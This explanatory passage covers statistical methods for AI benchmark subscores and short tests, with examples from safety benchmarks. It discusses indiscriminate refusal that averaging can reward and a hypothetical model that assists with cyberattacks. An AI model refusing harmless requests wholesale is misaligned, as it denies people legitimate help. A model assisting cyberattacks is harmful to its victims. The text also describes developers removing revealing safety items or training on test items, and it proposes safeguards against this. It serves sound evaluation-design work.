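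Let s be the observed subscore, s_t the true subscore, x the total, and r_s the reliability of the subscore. The subscore accounts for a share r_s of the variance in s_t. The total accounts for a share equal to its squared correlation with s_t. The subscore therefore adds value if

r_s > corr(s_t, x)²

Nobody can observe s_t, but the right-hand side is easy to calculate from observed scores if errors on different parts are independent:

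corr(s_t, x)² = [r_s Var(s) + Cov(s, rest)]² / [r_s Var(s) × Var(x)]

Here "rest" is the score on the other parts of the test. Suppose a test has two parts, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, that correlate at 0.6. The total has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2(0.6) = 3.2, so the right-hand side is (0.8 + 0.6)²/(0.8 × 3.2) = 0.77. This is less than 0.8, so both subscores are worth publishing, though only just. The table compares this case with two others:

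| | Reliability of each part | Correlation between true subscores | Share of variance the total predicts | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | Yes |
| More similar abilities | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | No |
| A quarter as many questions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 | No |

A subscore therefore has to be both distinct and reliable. According to Sinharay and colleagues, simulations suggest that it needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other true subscores. In a survey of 25 real tests, 16 had no subscore that added value. A test for primary school teachers had 30 questions in each of four subjects, but only its mathematics subscore added value.

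Subscores based on few questions can mislead. Using the same test, Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three similar forms, each with ten questions per subject. They picked out 373 people who looked weak in mathematics and strong in science on the first form. Only 49% of them did better in science than in mathematics on the second form. Sending the whole group to extra mathematics lessons based on the first form would have misdirected many of them.

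Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, give a shortcut that needs only two numbers:

value-added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51 r₁ − 0.67 r₂

Here r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for noise. A ratio above 1 means the subscore is worth publishing. For the three cases in the table, the equation gives 1.06, 0.96 and 0.90, while the exact ratios are 1.04, 0.95 and 0.90. The equation comes from simulations, so it is best for planning a test. With real data, an evaluator can calculate the exact ratio and test whether it is significantly above 1, using the methods described by Sinharay (2019).

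#### Subject scores on AI benchmarks

The subset of Humanity's Last Exam that Sharma and colleagues analysed has 22 questions in chemistry, 26 in physics and 18 in engineering. The models passed 17% of the questions on average. At that rate, a model would pass about four of the 22 chemistry questions, and luck alone could easily change that by two. The subject domains also don't behave as separate abilities in these data, so total scores would probably predict the true chemistry scores better than the chemistry subscores would. The full benchmark has around 175 chemistry questions, including ones with images and written answers, and could give a different result.

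MMLU-Pro's subject scores may be worth reporting separately, even though they correlate at 0.95 on average, and mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. The rule of thumb against separate scores at such high correlations is based on school tests, which have far fewer questions than MMLU-Pro's roughly 875 per subject. If models' scores in a subject have a standard deviation of 15 points, 875 questions give a reliability of about 0.99. That exceeds the roughly 0.975 a subscore needs to pass Haberman's criterion when there are 14 equally variable subjects that all correlate at 0.95.

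So MMLU-Pro's subject scores may well meet the criterion, even though they rank models almost identically. The criterion tests whether a subscore is more accurate than the total, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. An evaluator should also check how many pairs of models change order between subjects by more than the margin of error.

#### Combining the subscore with the total

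If a subscore is too noisy to publish alone, the evaluator can combine it with the total. In an example from Sinharay and colleagues, an imaginary candidate gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but is close to average on the whole test. The subscore alone gives an estimated true score of 13.1, the total alone gives 18.3, and the best combination gives 14.4. On this test, combined scores were more accurate than estimates from either score alone in all four subjects. They tend to be about as accurate as scores from multidimensional IRT and are much simpler to calculate.

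Combined scores could be risky for safety tests because they pull unusual results towards what the total predicts. If a model refuses almost every kind of harmful request but helps with cyberattacks, the combined score will understate the problem, especially when there are few cybercrime questions. It would be safer to publish the raw cybercrime result with its margin of error and to write more questions on that topic.

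### Short tests for each dimension

Separate scores need not make an evaluation more expensive. The three 25-item tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built for their safety factors contain less than 2% of the full suite. The researchers selected the items using three quarters of the models, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 different splits. The table compares the selected items with random sets of the same size:

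| Test | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selecting items helped the ranking most on truthfulness and made little difference on contextual harm. The advantage also shrinks in longer tests. Once tests reached 50 items, random items did at least as well as items chosen to suit each model on five of the eight benchmarks.

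The truthfulness test also shows why it helps to keep the dimensions apart. It recovered models' ranking on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73. When the researchers spread the same number of items across all eight benchmarks in one pooled test, the correlation fell to 0.60. It fell partly because the pooled test has fewer TruthfulQA questions. But if all eight benchmarks measured one ability, the questions from the other benchmarks would have made up for the missing ones.

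Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) shortened six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Their fixed tests cut the cost by 80% to 99.8%. One of their methods sorts the items into four levels of difficulty and picks from each in turn, so the short test covers the full range of difficulty.

However, they assume a single safety ability for each benchmark, and they judge a short test by how well it reproduces the ranking on the full benchmark. For HarmBench, that ranking mixes refusal with copyright, so a short test can score well by reproducing the mixture. It can also score fairly well by dropping most of the copyright items, which are only a quarter of the total. Setting a quota for each type of request would prevent this, but balancing the difficulty levels does not.

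Sha and Zhao tried the opposite approach and selected tasks for variety, adding whichever one raised effective dimensionality the most. Their set of 50 BigCodeBench tasks had an effective dimensionality of 37.8, compared with 4.2 for a random set. But noise also raises effective dimensionality, so this method may favour tasks that models pass or fail by luck. Checking first that each task gives consistent results on repeat runs would reduce the problem.

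### Risks in choosing questions and weights

#### Removing the questions that reveal unsafe behaviour

Ai2 considers the transparency of item statistics worth the risk that developers will misuse them, but misuse could change a score substantially. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, 80 blatant and 20 more subtle. Two models refuse all the blatant requests, but one refuses 18 of the subtle ones and the other refuses 3, so they score 98% and 83%. If someone removes the subtle requests, both models score 100%.

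A developer could easily make this look like routine maintenance, for instance by describing the 20 items as unusually hard. A good safeguard is to have someone else choose the items, using a rule published in advance. The evaluator can also report results on the removed items at least once. With a short test, a developer who learns which 25 items matter can also train a model on them. Drawing a new selection from a large private pool each time would make this harder.

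#### Discarding valid content

Test developers often remove items that correlate poorly with the total, since such items may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. On a mixed benchmark, this can remove every item that tests one of the abilities. In the invented benchmark, suppose any two arithmetic problems correlate at 0.3, so do any two medical questions, and the arithmetic problems are uncorrelated with the medical questions. Each of the 60 arithmetic problems then correlates with the total at 0.46, and each of the 40 medical questions at 0.31. Keeping only items above 0.4 would delete every medical question, although those questions measure medical knowledge just as well as the others measure arithmetic.

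The shortened benchmark would appear better because it would need only one dimension, but it would no longer test medicine. To avoid this, the evaluator can correlate each item with the other items in its group, and read an item before removing it.

#### Rewarding indiscriminate refusal

Averages can also encourage bad behaviour in models. Of the four benchmarks on Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' refusal factor, three reward refusal and one penalises it. If a developer makes a model refuse 10 percentage points more of every kind of request, three scores rise by 10 and one falls by 10, so the average rises by 5 even though the model has become no better at recognising harm.

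Averaging the three harmful-request benchmarks first, then weighting that average equally with the over-refusal score, would remove the gain. Publishing the two scores separately is better still, because users disagree about how many refused harmless requests they would accept to prevent one harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights of any combined score.

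### A model report

Results about dimensions apply only to certain questions, models and dates. Stewart and colleagues state this clearly, tying their findings to version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety, which they accessed on 21 June 2026. The following invented report does the same for the benchmark of arithmetic and medicine:

> Version 1.2 of the benchmark has 60 arithmetic problems and 40 questions of medical fact, all in English with fixed answer keys. Between 2 and 13 November 2026, the evaluators ran it once on each of 120 models from 31 developers, after excluding 46 near-copies of other models. No answers are missing. The evaluators report two scores and no total, because a statistical model with two abilities predicted hidden answers better than a model with one in all 20 random splits of the data. The same two groups of questions appeared when they left out each of the five largest developers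 in turn. The reliability is 0.91 for arithmetic and 0.87 for medicine, so each subscore predicts its own true score better than the total would (the total would predict 75% and 52% of the variance). The estimated correlation between the two abilities is 0.39 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.56, from resampling whole developers). Model A scored 83% (72–91%) in arithmetic and 25% (14–40%) in medicine, while model B scored 50% (38–62%) and 75% (60–86%). These 95% intervals reflect the limited number of questions, but not changes in the prompt or variation between repeat runs. Model A is better at these arithmetic problems and model B at these medical questions. Users who need one number should weight the two scores by the share of each kind of work they do. On these estimates, A comes out ahead if arithmetic is more than 60% of the work, though the exact threshold is uncertain. "Arithmetic" and "medicine"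 are names for groups of questions, and the results do not show that a single ability causes the answers in each group. All the medical questions test recall, so the medicine score does not cover diagnosis or advice to patients. The two abilities may correlate differently in newer models, and the evaluators will repeat the analysis in May 2027. The table of passes and fails, the prompts and the code are public.
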